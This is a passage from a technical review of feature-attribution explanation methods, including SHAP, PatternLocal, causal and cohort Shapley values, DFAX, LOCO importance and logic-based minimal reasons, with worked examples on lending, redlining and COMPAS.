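- The logistic regression was less accurate, at 79.2% against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree ensembles.
- Models that make the same yes-or-no prediction may still give very different probabilities.
- The study used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for the logistic regression. With LIME, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.
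- A controlled comparison found a correlation of exactly 1.000 between XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Under XGBoost's default settings the seed normally has no effect, so this probably compared a model with itself.
- Neural networks also disagreed with one another, with correlations below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

A tree ensemble can represent interactions between features that a logistic regression on the same columns cannot, so the two models compute different functions and should have different explanations. Their disagreement therefore does not show that the SHAP values were wrong. It is a problem for a scientist who treats one model's SHAP values as facts about the population, because the population did not change when the model did. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations across several models for each case, and treating the explanation as unreliable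 if the average is below 0.5. This check suits the scientist, but not a borrower who faces only one model.

### The Pattern approach

The Pattern approach, which Haufe and others introduced for brain imaging in 2014, replaces a linear model's weights with a measure of how each feature varies with the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, f(x)) = \sum_k \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\,w_k$$

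Here $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$. In the example, the score is 0.91 for blood pressure and 0 for age. The classifier has subtracted the part of the noise that age predicts, so what remains does not vary with age.

Age gets a score of zero only because the classifier is optimal. Developers often penalise large weights during training, and if this changed age's weight from −0.71 to −0.5, its Pattern score would be 0.11. Pattern also gives nonzero scores to features that the model ignores but that are correlated with its output. In the redlining example, where district and ethnicity always matched, both would get the same score even though the model used only the district. Pattern is therefore a poor guide to which columns a model uses. When the output is the product of two coin flips, both flips get a score of zero, because neither is correlated with the output on its own.

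Researchers have since extended Pattern to models that add up a separate curve for each feature (PatternGAM). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes PatternLocal, which extends Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models. Like LIME, PatternLocal fits a linear surrogate near the explained input. It then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real training cases, giving more weight to those close to the input.

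Gjølbye and colleagues test PatternLocal on a problem with two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a distractor $d$. The model sees $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the target is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best classifier uses $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so its gradient usually gives $x_3$ a substantial score. They derive a PatternLocal score of zero for $x_3$. However, the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving more weight to nearby cases changes those covariances.

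Suppose the signals and the distractor all have variance 1, and the weights follow a bell curve with variance 1 centered on an input where $s_1 = -1$ and $s_2 = 1$. The gradient is proportional to (1, −1, −2), and the PatternLocal scores to (1, −1, −1). The suppressor's share falls, but it approaches zero only as the weighting becomes so broad that the explanation is hardly local. In this problem, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also each independent of the target, so even the intended answer violates the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it.

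PatternLocal still did well on artificial images in which a classifier had to recognise small block shapes against noise. It clearly beat LIME, Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, it did no better than two edge detectors, which do not use the classifier. The edge detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known answers for a separate set of images, which nobody could do when explaining a real model.

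The method needs enough representative training data near each input it explains. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every input. Standardised brain scans roughly meet this second requirement, but ordinary photographs do not, because the same pixel may show an eye in one and the sky in another.

### Whether explanation requires a causal model

Martin and Haufe argue that data alone cannot solve the suppressor problem. In their example, patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test, and 15% of them have diabetes. The reading rises with the amount of carbohydrate eaten and is 40 points higher if the patient has diabetes. Under their formula, a reading of 130 means an 87% chance of diabetes after 40 units of carbohydrate, but only 1% after 80, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values therefore give carbohydrate a negative score, and a careless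 reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Their remedy, cc-Shapley, changes what it means to know the other features. Instead of observing that glucose is 130, it imagines setting glucose to 130 from outside, which breaks the link between glucose and its causes:

$$I_{\text{do}(S)}(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_j, \text{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{do}(S)]$$

Here $\text{do}(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ by intervention. If glucose has been set artificially, the size of breakfast gives no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. The calculation needs a causal graph, which is a diagram showing which variables affect which. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that getting a valid one often takes expert knowledge. The calculation also explains the target $y$ rather than the output of any particular model, so a patient could not use it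 to learn why a hospital's model raised an alarm.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that all explanation of AI requires a causal model. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the workings of the AI model and its individual decisions. An answer counts as accurate and complete if it matches the true causal model. According to one theorem, knowing the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions, provided there are no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. According to another, anyone with a different causal model will get at least one of the six wrong.

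The proof of necessity assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Karimi replies that the theorems define an ideal to approximate, as the best possible classifier does for prediction. Even so, a wrong causal model may answer a particular borrower's question correctly. If the question is about the model's output, the trained model is the causal model, and an analyst can intervene on it freely. Without knowing anything about the economy, we can check that an income of £45,000 gets the borrower a loan. Karimi's argument is much stronger for questions about the world, such as whether the higher income would make the borrower more likely to repay.

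Critics of causal methods object that people can rarely check the assumptions involved. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that causal claims depend on assumptions about hidden common causes, the type of model and the quality of measurement, as well as on experiments or something close to them. Suppose borrowers with longer account histories repay more often. A long relationship with the bank may make people more reliable, or a steady job may lead to both long relationships and repayment. If the bank does not record job stability, its data can fit either explanation, but waiting another year would reduce a borrower's risk of default only if the first is true.

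Karimi concedes most of this. The true causal model is rarely available, several causal graphs can fit the same data perfectly, and the data needed to find the right one can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Karimi also accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, but maintains that an approximate causal model is better than none when people intend to act on the explanation.

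Some researchers try to infer the causal structure automatically. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates a causal graph from the data and uses it to adjust the attributions. *FADO* (2026) trains a model on many synthetic datasets with known causes. Given a table of up to 64 features, the model predicts what intervening on each feature would do. An analyst no longer has to draw a graph by hand, but the answer depends on the graph-finding algorithm's assumptions or on how closely the synthetic datasets resemble the real one. The bank cannot check either from its table, since both stories about account history would produce the same records.

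## Impossible inputs, and explanations computed from observed data

Many explanation methods change some features of a case and leave the rest alone. This can create an impossible input, a combination of values that does not or cannot occur in the data. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) gives the example of a person who graduated before being born. Mixing the records of two hospital patients can produce a patient whose average blood oxygen is below their minimum, and mixing the coordinates of two houses can put a house in a lake.

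A model's outputs for impossible inputs may not reflect its normal behaviour, because training corrects a model only on cases in the training data. Suppose the bank's model also used the applicant's age, and added 50 points whenever an account was older than its holder. No real applicant's score would change, so no test on real applicants could detect the rule. But an interventional Shapley calculation might combine a 20-year-old's age with a pensioner's 40 years of account history, and the 50 points would then enter its averages. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an experiment in which a model was altered only where there were hardly any data. Its test error stayed at zero, but its interventional Shapley values changed, a weakness that a dishonest developer could exploit. Outputs for impossible inputs still describe the function accurately, but they are a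 poor guide to why the bank refused an ordinary applicant.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often impossible inputs lead to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden coin flip, so all 20 were near 0 or all 20 near 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every case correctly. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Interventional Shapley values failed for about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional values failed because combining part of a case near 0 with part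 of a case near 1 creates a new outlier.

### The Bank of England staff test

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports a test of four popular explanation methods on correlated features. Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with mostly weakly correlated features (median absolute correlation about 0.20). In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which is the accuracy a model loses from shuffling one column. They compared these rankings with the ranking of the true weights, focusing on the top ten features,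 and repeated the procedure 500 times.

The rank correlations were close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three features with the largest true weights dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

These results are strong evidence against reading a feature ranking as a fact about how the data arose. They are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because the test compares the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model learned. If a random forest relies on one of two correlated features instead of the other, a faithful attribution should report that, but this test would count it as an error. For a linear regression, interventional SHAP multiplies each fitted weight by the feature's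 distance from its average, so correlation can distort the scores only by distorting the fitted weights. The test therefore does not separate the harm done by impossible inputs from the effect of models learning different weights.

Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use. They suggest explaining related features as groups and examining how a model's output changes under structured "what if" variations.

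### Filling the gaps with a learned model

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs in principle, but a dataset with many features, or with continuous ones, may contain no case that shares the known values apart from the explained one. Frye and colleagues therefore trained a generator to invent matching cases. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a case into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The method works as follows:

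1. An encoder learns to compress complete cases into a short code $z$, and a decoder learns to turn the code back into a case.
2. Another encoder learns to guess the code from the known features $x_S$ alone.
3. To fill a gap, the program draws a code from that guess and decodes it into a complete case.
4. The program runs the explained model on many such cases and averages the outputs.

In symbols, the generator's estimate of how complete cases $x'$ are distributed, given the known features, is

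$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz$$

where $r$ is the guess from the known features and $p$ is the decoder. Frye and colleagues also tried skipping the generator and training a surrogate to predict the explained model's output directly from the known features.

They scored each method by the squared gap between the explained model's real output and the value estimated from some of the features, averaged over many cases and feature sets. This average cannot be zero, since a few features do not determine the output. Their drug-use dataset has only ten yes-or-no features, so it contains enough matching cases to calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. Combining unrelated cases gave an error of 0.0634, the generator 0.0536 and the surrogate 0.0441. Compared with combining unrelated cases, the generator removed about half of the avoidable error and the surrogate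 removed nearly all of it. The conditional average minimises this measure by definition, so the higher error from combining unrelated cases does not mean that this method estimates interventional values badly.

In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) tested learned fill-in models on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values. Some sequences imitated a moving human skeleton, and some were periodic, like walking. The table shows one minus the correlation between the estimated and correct credits when credit is divided among stretches of time, so 0 is perfect. The copied values are meant to estimate the interventional Shapley values, and the other three methods the conditional ones.

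| Data | Values copied from other cases | Variational autoencoder | Flow model | Exact conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Skeleton | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Periodic | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Periodic skeleton | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

Even the exact distribution has some error, because the program averaged only five random draws from it. The autoencoder did very well on the first three datasets, but the flow model, another learned generator, did about as badly as copying. Both generators failed on periodic data, where every stretch of a sequence contains the same information. The correct credits are therefore nearly equal, and a small error can ruin the correlation. The exact distribution did not fail on this data, so the generators' own errors also contributed. When Papillon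 and colleagues divided the credit among joints instead of stretches of time, the autoencoder's error on the two periodic datasets fell to 0.19 and 0.22.

They recommend checking that a fill-in model can reconstruct hidden parts of real cases before using it, and using simple replacement values if it cannot. Their own procedure can reintroduce impossible inputs unnoticed, because it averages the filled-in values and then runs the classifier once, instead of running it on every filled-in case and averaging the outputs. For example, a feature that can only be 0 or 1 might get an averaged value of 0.5.

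As with the generative paths for Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate component did not reliably give a better explanation. In one simulation in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), regressions that predicted the explained model's output from the known features beat generators at every correlation level tested. Better estimates would not settle whether people should want conditional values at all. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives confidence intervals for population averages of conditional values, but calls the choice between the two versions "not a settled matter".

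### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues avoid both impossible inputs and generators by using only cases that someone has actually observed. Their method, cohort Shapley, never changes a feature's value. It starts with everyone in the dataset and asks how the average output changes as the group narrows to people who resemble the explained case, the target. There are four steps:

1. For each feature, choose a rule that decides whether another case is similar to the target. For a yes-or-no feature, similar can mean equal. For income, it might mean within £5,000.
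2. For each set of features $S$, collect the cohort $C(S)$, which contains every case that is similar to the target on all the features in $S$. The other features can have any values.
3. Average the model's outputs over the cohort: $v(S) = \frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i \in C(S)} f(x_i)$.
4. Add the features one at a time, so that the cohort shrinks towards the target, and record how much each addition changes the average. A feature's credit is its mean change over all possible orders.

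The last step applies the ordinary Shapley formula to cohort averages. Every cohort includes the target, so none is empty.

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) illustrates the method with three features that are each 0 or 1 and the model $f = x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$, which outputs 1 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for every other input. The target is (0, 0, 0), and two values count as similar only if they are equal.

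| Features that must match the target | Average output if all eight combinations are equally common | Average output if (1, 1, 0) cannot occur |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| any two, or all three | 0 | 0 |

If all eight combinations are equally common, the credits have to explain why the target's output is 1/8 below average. Three features can arrive in six orders. In two of them $x_1$ comes first and lowers the average from 1/8 to 0. In one it comes straight after $x_3$ and lowers the average from 1/4 to 0. In the other three it changes nothing. Its credit is therefore

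$$\phi_1 = \frac{2(-\tfrac18) + (-\tfrac14)}{6} = -\frac{1}{12}$$

By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets −1/12. The feature $x_3$ changes the average only when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders. In those orders it raises the average from 1/8 to 1/4, so it gets 1/24.

If (1, 1, 0) cannot occur, the model outputs 0 for every real case. The target's output is the same as everyone else's, and all three credits are zero. An interventional calculation on the same seven combinations, each equally common, would replace $x_3$ in the case (1, 1, 1) with the target's 0, creating the impossible input. The credits would then be −1/42, −1/42 and 1/21 because of the model's output for an input that never occurs.

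Cohort Shapley needs a list of the model's outputs but not the model itself. Mase and colleagues could therefore apply it to 5,278 defendants with COMPAS scores, even though the company that sells COMPAS keeps the model secret. They grouped ages into three bands and prior arrest counts into five. The model does not use race as a feature, but Cohort Shapley gave race a positive credit for every Black defendant's predicted risk and a negative credit for every White defendant's.

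This finding does not show that COMPAS responds to race in any way beyond the features it uses. Cohort Shapley can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, because matching on that feature also changes the cohort's other characteristics. In the three-feature example, the model $x_1 - 2x_2$ ignores $x_3$, but $x_3$ gets a credit of 2/63 if (1, 1, 0) cannot occur. As with conditional Shapley values, such credit helps an auditor who suspects indirect discrimination but not a borrower who wants advice.

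The similarity rule also affects the COMPAS result. It puts defendants aged 26 and 44 in the same band, so if Black defendants in that band are younger on average, the explanation may attribute some of the effect of age to race. Mase and colleagues cite work that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history.

The similarity rule is an added assumption, and extreme rules make the method useless. If similar means exactly equal and no two people share a value for any feature, matching on any one feature leaves only the target in the cohort. The first feature matched then gets all the credit, so averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model computes. If the rule is so loose that everyone counts as similar, no feature gets any credit. Mase and colleagues suggest dividing continuous features into a modest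 number of bands, and cite research that found little benefit beyond five bands in some problems and about ten in others. They prefer this to "yet another black box" such as an autoencoder because anyone can see who the target was compared with. A borrower can dispute a lender's choice of a £5,000 margin, for example, while few people could dispute the weights of a generator.

Another problem is that cohorts quickly become small. Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 applicants and ten independent features, each divided into five equally full bands. A cohort that matches the target on four features contains about 80 people, and one that matches on seven will often contain only the target. Averages over a handful of people are unreliable, and once only the target remains, features added later in that order get no credit. Correlated features make the cohorts of typical people larger, but someone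 with an unusual combination of values will have few matches however large the dataset is.

When every feature is in bands or categories, cohort Shapley is the conditional Shapley value for the recorded data, so it too gives the same explanations for two models whose outputs match on every recorded case. It measures how outputs vary among real people, which is not always what someone means by "how the model works".

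### Comparing the distribution of each feature

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, published in November 2025, use observed cases in a simpler way. Their method, DFAX (Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations), divides the dataset into the cases that the classifier puts in the same class as the target and all the others. For each feature $j$, it then calculates

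$$I_j = K_j(x_j \mid \text{same class}) - K_j(x_j \mid \text{other classes})$$

where $K_j$ measures how densely the group's values cluster around the target's value $x_j$. An income of £30,000 gets a high score as a reason for refusal if many refused applicants earn about that much and few accepted ones do.

For the model $x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$ with all eight combinations equally common, seven cases are in class 0 and only (1, 1, 0) is in class 1. If we count only exact matches, $x_1 = 0$ in four of the seven cases in class 0 and not in the case in class 1, so $x_1$ scores 4/7 as a reason for the target's class. The feature $x_2$ scores the same, and $x_3$ scores 3/7 − 1 = −4/7. Cohort Shapley gives the same directions, but its score for $x_3$ is only half as large in magnitude as the other two. If (1, 1, 0) cannot occur, the DFAX formula has no other class to compare the target with.

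DFAX evaluates each feature on its own, so it needs no cohorts, is fast, and does not run out of matching cases. For the same reason, it cannot detect interactions between features. If a classifier outputs the product of two coin flips, as in the earlier example, both flips get a score of zero. DFAX also gives the same score to two features that always match, even if the classifier uses only one of them.

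Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images. In a deletion test that replaced the highest-scored features with random numbers, DFAX averaged 0.324, compared with 0.460 for the next-best method and 0.571 for a random ranking (lower is better). The test feeds the classifier artificial cases, which Li and Ting argue explanations should never depend on. They reply that these cases serve only to assess a finished explanation. DFAX therefore follows their rule, but its good scores are still evidence about how the classifier responds to inputs it would not normally meet. Li and Ting also used such scores to choose how wide a range of values counts as close. Tuning DFAX this way requires running the classifier again, although producing an explanation does not.

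### Leaving a feature out and training again

Another way to avoid impossible inputs is to train a new model without the feature and see how much worse it predicts. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed this under the name leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, where "covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature. They split the records at random into two halves. On one half they train a model $\hat\mu$ with all the features and another, $\hat\mu_{-j}$, without feature $j$. On each case in the other half, they calculate the added error

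$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$$

where $Y$ is the true value of the target variable. Both models see only real cases, and nobody has to invent a value for the missing feature.

LOCO is easier to calculate by hand with squared errors. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, define this version as the lowest possible average squared error without the feature minus the lowest possible with it. In the earlier example, $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. With both features, adding them gives $Y$ exactly, so the error is 0. Without $X_1$, only $X_2$ remains, which is independent of $Y$, so the best prediction is always 0 and the error is 1. Without $X_2$, the best prediction is $X_1/2$ and the error is 0.5. The importance is therefore 1 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$. LOCO is thus correctly positive for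 the suppressor variable $X_2$, which improves the prediction when $X_1$ is available.

Two identical features both get zero importance, because a new model trained without one can use the other. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that this happens even when the features are highly predictive. Strong correlation has nearly the same effect. If $Y$ is the sum of two features and noise, and each feature has variance 1, the importance of either is $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The importance falls from 1 when $\rho = 0$ to 0.19 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.02 when $\rho = 0.99$. Removing both features together would reveal their joint importance, but someone first has to decide which features to group.

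### What the confidence intervals require

LOCO's main attraction is that its uncertainty can be measured with very few assumptions. Lei and colleagues require the cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, but they do not require the model to be correct. For the average added error, they use the familiar interval

$$\hat\theta_j \pm z_{\alpha/2}\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n/2}}$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\Delta_j$ over the $n/2$ cases in the second half, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This interval is approximate, and it needs enough cases and a finite variance. For the median added error, the sign test is valid for any sample size if the added errors have a continuous distribution. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also requires that distribution to be symmetric. An analyst who tests many features has to widen the intervals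 accordingly.

Lei and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 200 cases and 500 features, of which only five affected the target. A linear model trained on half the cases selected those five and 12 irrelevant ones. The intervals for the five real features were well above zero, while those for the other 12 were around zero.

The intervals describe the two models trained on one particular half of the data, so another split could give a different answer. *xplainfi* (2026), the paper describing a program for the statistical language R, recommends training the models repeatedly if the learning algorithm is random, but this adds to an already large amount of computation.

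Claims about the lowest possible errors in the whole population are harder to justify, especially for unimportant features. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain in *Semi-knockoffs* why the standard t-test fails for these features. If a feature adds nothing, the best models with and without it are the same, so the variance of the difference between their errors shrinks to zero and the usual bell-curve approximation no longer holds. To fix this, Verdinelli and Wasserman replace the standard error $\text{se}$ with $\sqrt{\text{se}^2 + c^2/n}$ for some constant $c$, which makes the interval valid but wider than necessary near zero. Testing the two models on separate data also works, but makes real effects harder to detect.

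Reyero Lobo and colleagues use a different test, which doesn't require splitting the data and works with a model that has already been trained. They make two artificial versions of a feature by predicting it and adding a random residual. The first prediction uses only the other features, and the second also uses the target variable. If the feature contains no extra information about the target variable, the model's errors should be equally large with both versions; otherwise, they should be smaller with the second. The exact guarantee assumes that both predictions are perfect. For predictions estimated from data, the paper offers weaker results and a conjecture. The test still feeds the model artificial values, although these take the other features into account.

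### Sharing credit between correlated features

To correct LOCO's low scores for correlated features, Verdinelli and Wasserman calculate what a feature's importance would be if it were independent of the others. This reintroduces the problem of impossible inputs, because it requires predictions for combinations of feature values that the data hardly contain. They found that this could make the estimates poor, and suggest assuming a partly linear model instead.

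*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) transforms the features into independent ones, measures their importance, and divides it among the original features. The method needs no retraining, but its results depend on the chosen transformation. For linear models with normally distributed features, it gives the same result as an older formula for dividing the variance that a regression explains. The table applies the three measures to the example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and to two identical features that each predict $Y$ perfectly.

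| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Each of two identical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decorrelated importance | 2 | 1 | the data cannot determine it |
| Disentangled importance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

$Y$ has a variance of 1, and the disentangled scores add up to 1. The decorrelated scores add up to 3 because they describe an imaginary population in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.

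LOCO measures what a feature adds to prediction when all the others are available. Du and colleagues argue that it is the right way to measure this, and not a failed attempt at sharing credit. A hospital deciding whether an expensive blood test is worth buying should use LOCO, since a test that only repeats the information in cheaper ones should score zero.

LOCO is much less suitable for explaining a decision by one fixed model. In the redlining example, the lender's model used the applicant's district, and district and ethnicity always matched. LOCO gives both features a score of zero, because a model retrained without one could predict equally well from the other. A refused applicant would learn from these scores that the lender did not need the district column, but not that the model had used it to refuse the loan.

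## Exact explanations: logical proofs and interpretable models

For some models, a program can prove a statement about the trained model itself, without retraining it or relying on recorded cases. The usual statement names a set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the output. A set $S$ is sufficient for an input $x$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{D}: \quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

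where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of inputs that the analyst allows and $f$ returns a decision. A minimal sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it. It need not be the shortest one. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give an example where features 2 and 3 form a minimal reason together, although feature 1 is enough on its own.

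### Freeing features one at a time

The standard way to find a minimal reason relies on a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any allowed value.
3. Use the solver to look for an input with a different output, varying only the features that are now free.
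4. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Do the same for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form the reason.

The model $f = x_1 \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } x_3)$ has features that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 0). Freeing $x_3$ cannot change the output, so $x_3$ stays free. Freeing $x_2$ as well allows (1, 0, 0), which gives 0, so $x_2$ must stay fixed. Freeing $x_1$ instead allows (0, 1, 0), which also gives 0, so $x_1$ must stay fixed too. The reason is therefore $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$. It is the only minimal reason, because setting either feature to 0 on its own changes the output.

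The reason for a refusal can depend heavily on $\mathcal{D}$. The bank's refused applicant has an income of £30,000 and two years of history. If income may vary by up to £10,000 and history by up to a year, the score can reach 68, which is enough for a loan. With income fixed it can reach only 56, and with history fixed only 55, so either feature alone is a minimal reason for the refusal. The procedure returns whichever it tries to free last. It should not free both just because each passed a separate check. If we halve the permitted changes, the score cannot exceed 56 and the reason is empty. If we remove the limits, the only reason is income and history together, which tells the applicant very little.

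### Shapley values for the same input

For $f = x_1 \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } x_3)$, suppose all eight inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so the interventional and conditional value functions agree:

| Features fixed at their actual values | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| $x_1$ | 3/4 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1/2 |
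| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of about 0.42 for $x_1$, 0.29 for $x_2$ and −0.08 for $x_3$. The third feature gets a nonzero score although no minimal reason contains it. Learning that $x_3 = 0$ lowers the average output by 1/8 when $x_3$ comes first, which happens in two orders, and by 1/4 when it comes straight after $x_1$, which happens in one. It changes nothing in the other three orders, so the average over all six is $-\tfrac{1}{12}$.

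### The logical case against SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal reason. The relevant features are exactly those that appear in minimal sets of changes that alter the output. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that scores that conflict with relevance mislead people.

They imagine a college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for the rest. The prediction being explained is for an honours student from an urban household who studies science. The only minimal reason for it is her honours status. In the second row of the table, only the predictions for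 arts students outside the honours programme change.

| Predictions for arts students without honours | Honours | Urban household | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

In the first row, honours status is the only relevant feature but scores zero, while both irrelevant features have nonzero scores. Honours status scores zero because two effects cancel: it lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1 if it comes first, and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if it comes straight after the field of study. The student's explanation therefore depends on predictions for students quite unlike her. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods relies on the same weakness.

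This example is contrived, but milder mismatches are common. Marques-Silva and Huang examined every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. More than 99% showed at least one kind of mismatch, though none showed the complete reversal in the table's first row. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they analysed a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs, some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. The same was true for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges the ripeness of fruit. These counts cover all combinations of feature values, which may include patients who could not exist, so they do not measure how often a doctor would meet the problem.

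One reply is that minimal reasons and Shapley values answer different questions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes explanations that find features sufficient to preserve or change the output from those that measure contributions to it. Huang and Marques-Silva considered this reply in 2023 and rejected it. They doubted that the scores in their examples could have any meaning that would not mislead a decision-maker.

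The student's −0.50 for science does have a modest meaning, as a correct average of how far learning her field of study moves the expected prediction. It does not describe how to change her prediction, since switching to arts would leave it at one activity. Huang and Marques-Silva have a stronger argument when they quote an early promise made for Shapley explanations, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The promise holds only if "influence" covers the model's behaviour on every input, and few readers of a single student's explanation would take it that way.

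### Corrected scores

According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), SHAP's flaws come solely from its value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep the Shapley formula and replace the average output with

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the three-feature model, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. For the honours student, honours status scores 1 and the other features score 0. A feature now scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and the scores also work for classes that have no numerical order. However, the scores have no signs, so they no longer show that $x_3 = 0$ counted against the output on average.

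Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, so the corrected scores pass by construction and SHAP fails by the same definition. Their experiments compare the top five features from SHAP and from the corrected scores on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 on handwritten digits but 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, though they conclude that there is "essentially no correlation". We should expect low overlap from two different value functions anyway, even if both programs calculate perfectly.

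Other researchers combine reasons differently. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes a wider family of scores derived from Shapley values as candidates for repairing SHAP. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), however, argues that the Shapley value is unsuitable for combining minimal reasons.

### What a proof costs

A proof that covers every combination of feature values also covers impossible inputs. In the redlining example, district ($x_1$) and ethnicity ($x_2$) always match. For the model $f = x_1x_2$ and a person with both features equal to 1, the only minimal reason contains both features if the proof covers all four combinations. If it covers only the combinations that occur in real people, either feature is enough. But either feature is then also enough for the model $f = x_1$, so ethnicity becomes a sufficient reason for an output that the model computed from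 district alone.

Létoffé and colleagues also describe a version that takes less computation because it checks a reason only against sampled or recorded cases. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, but its guarantee covers only those cases and can be empty when data are sparse. If nobody else in the bank's records earns exactly £30,000, income alone counts as sufficient, because the records contain no counterexample.

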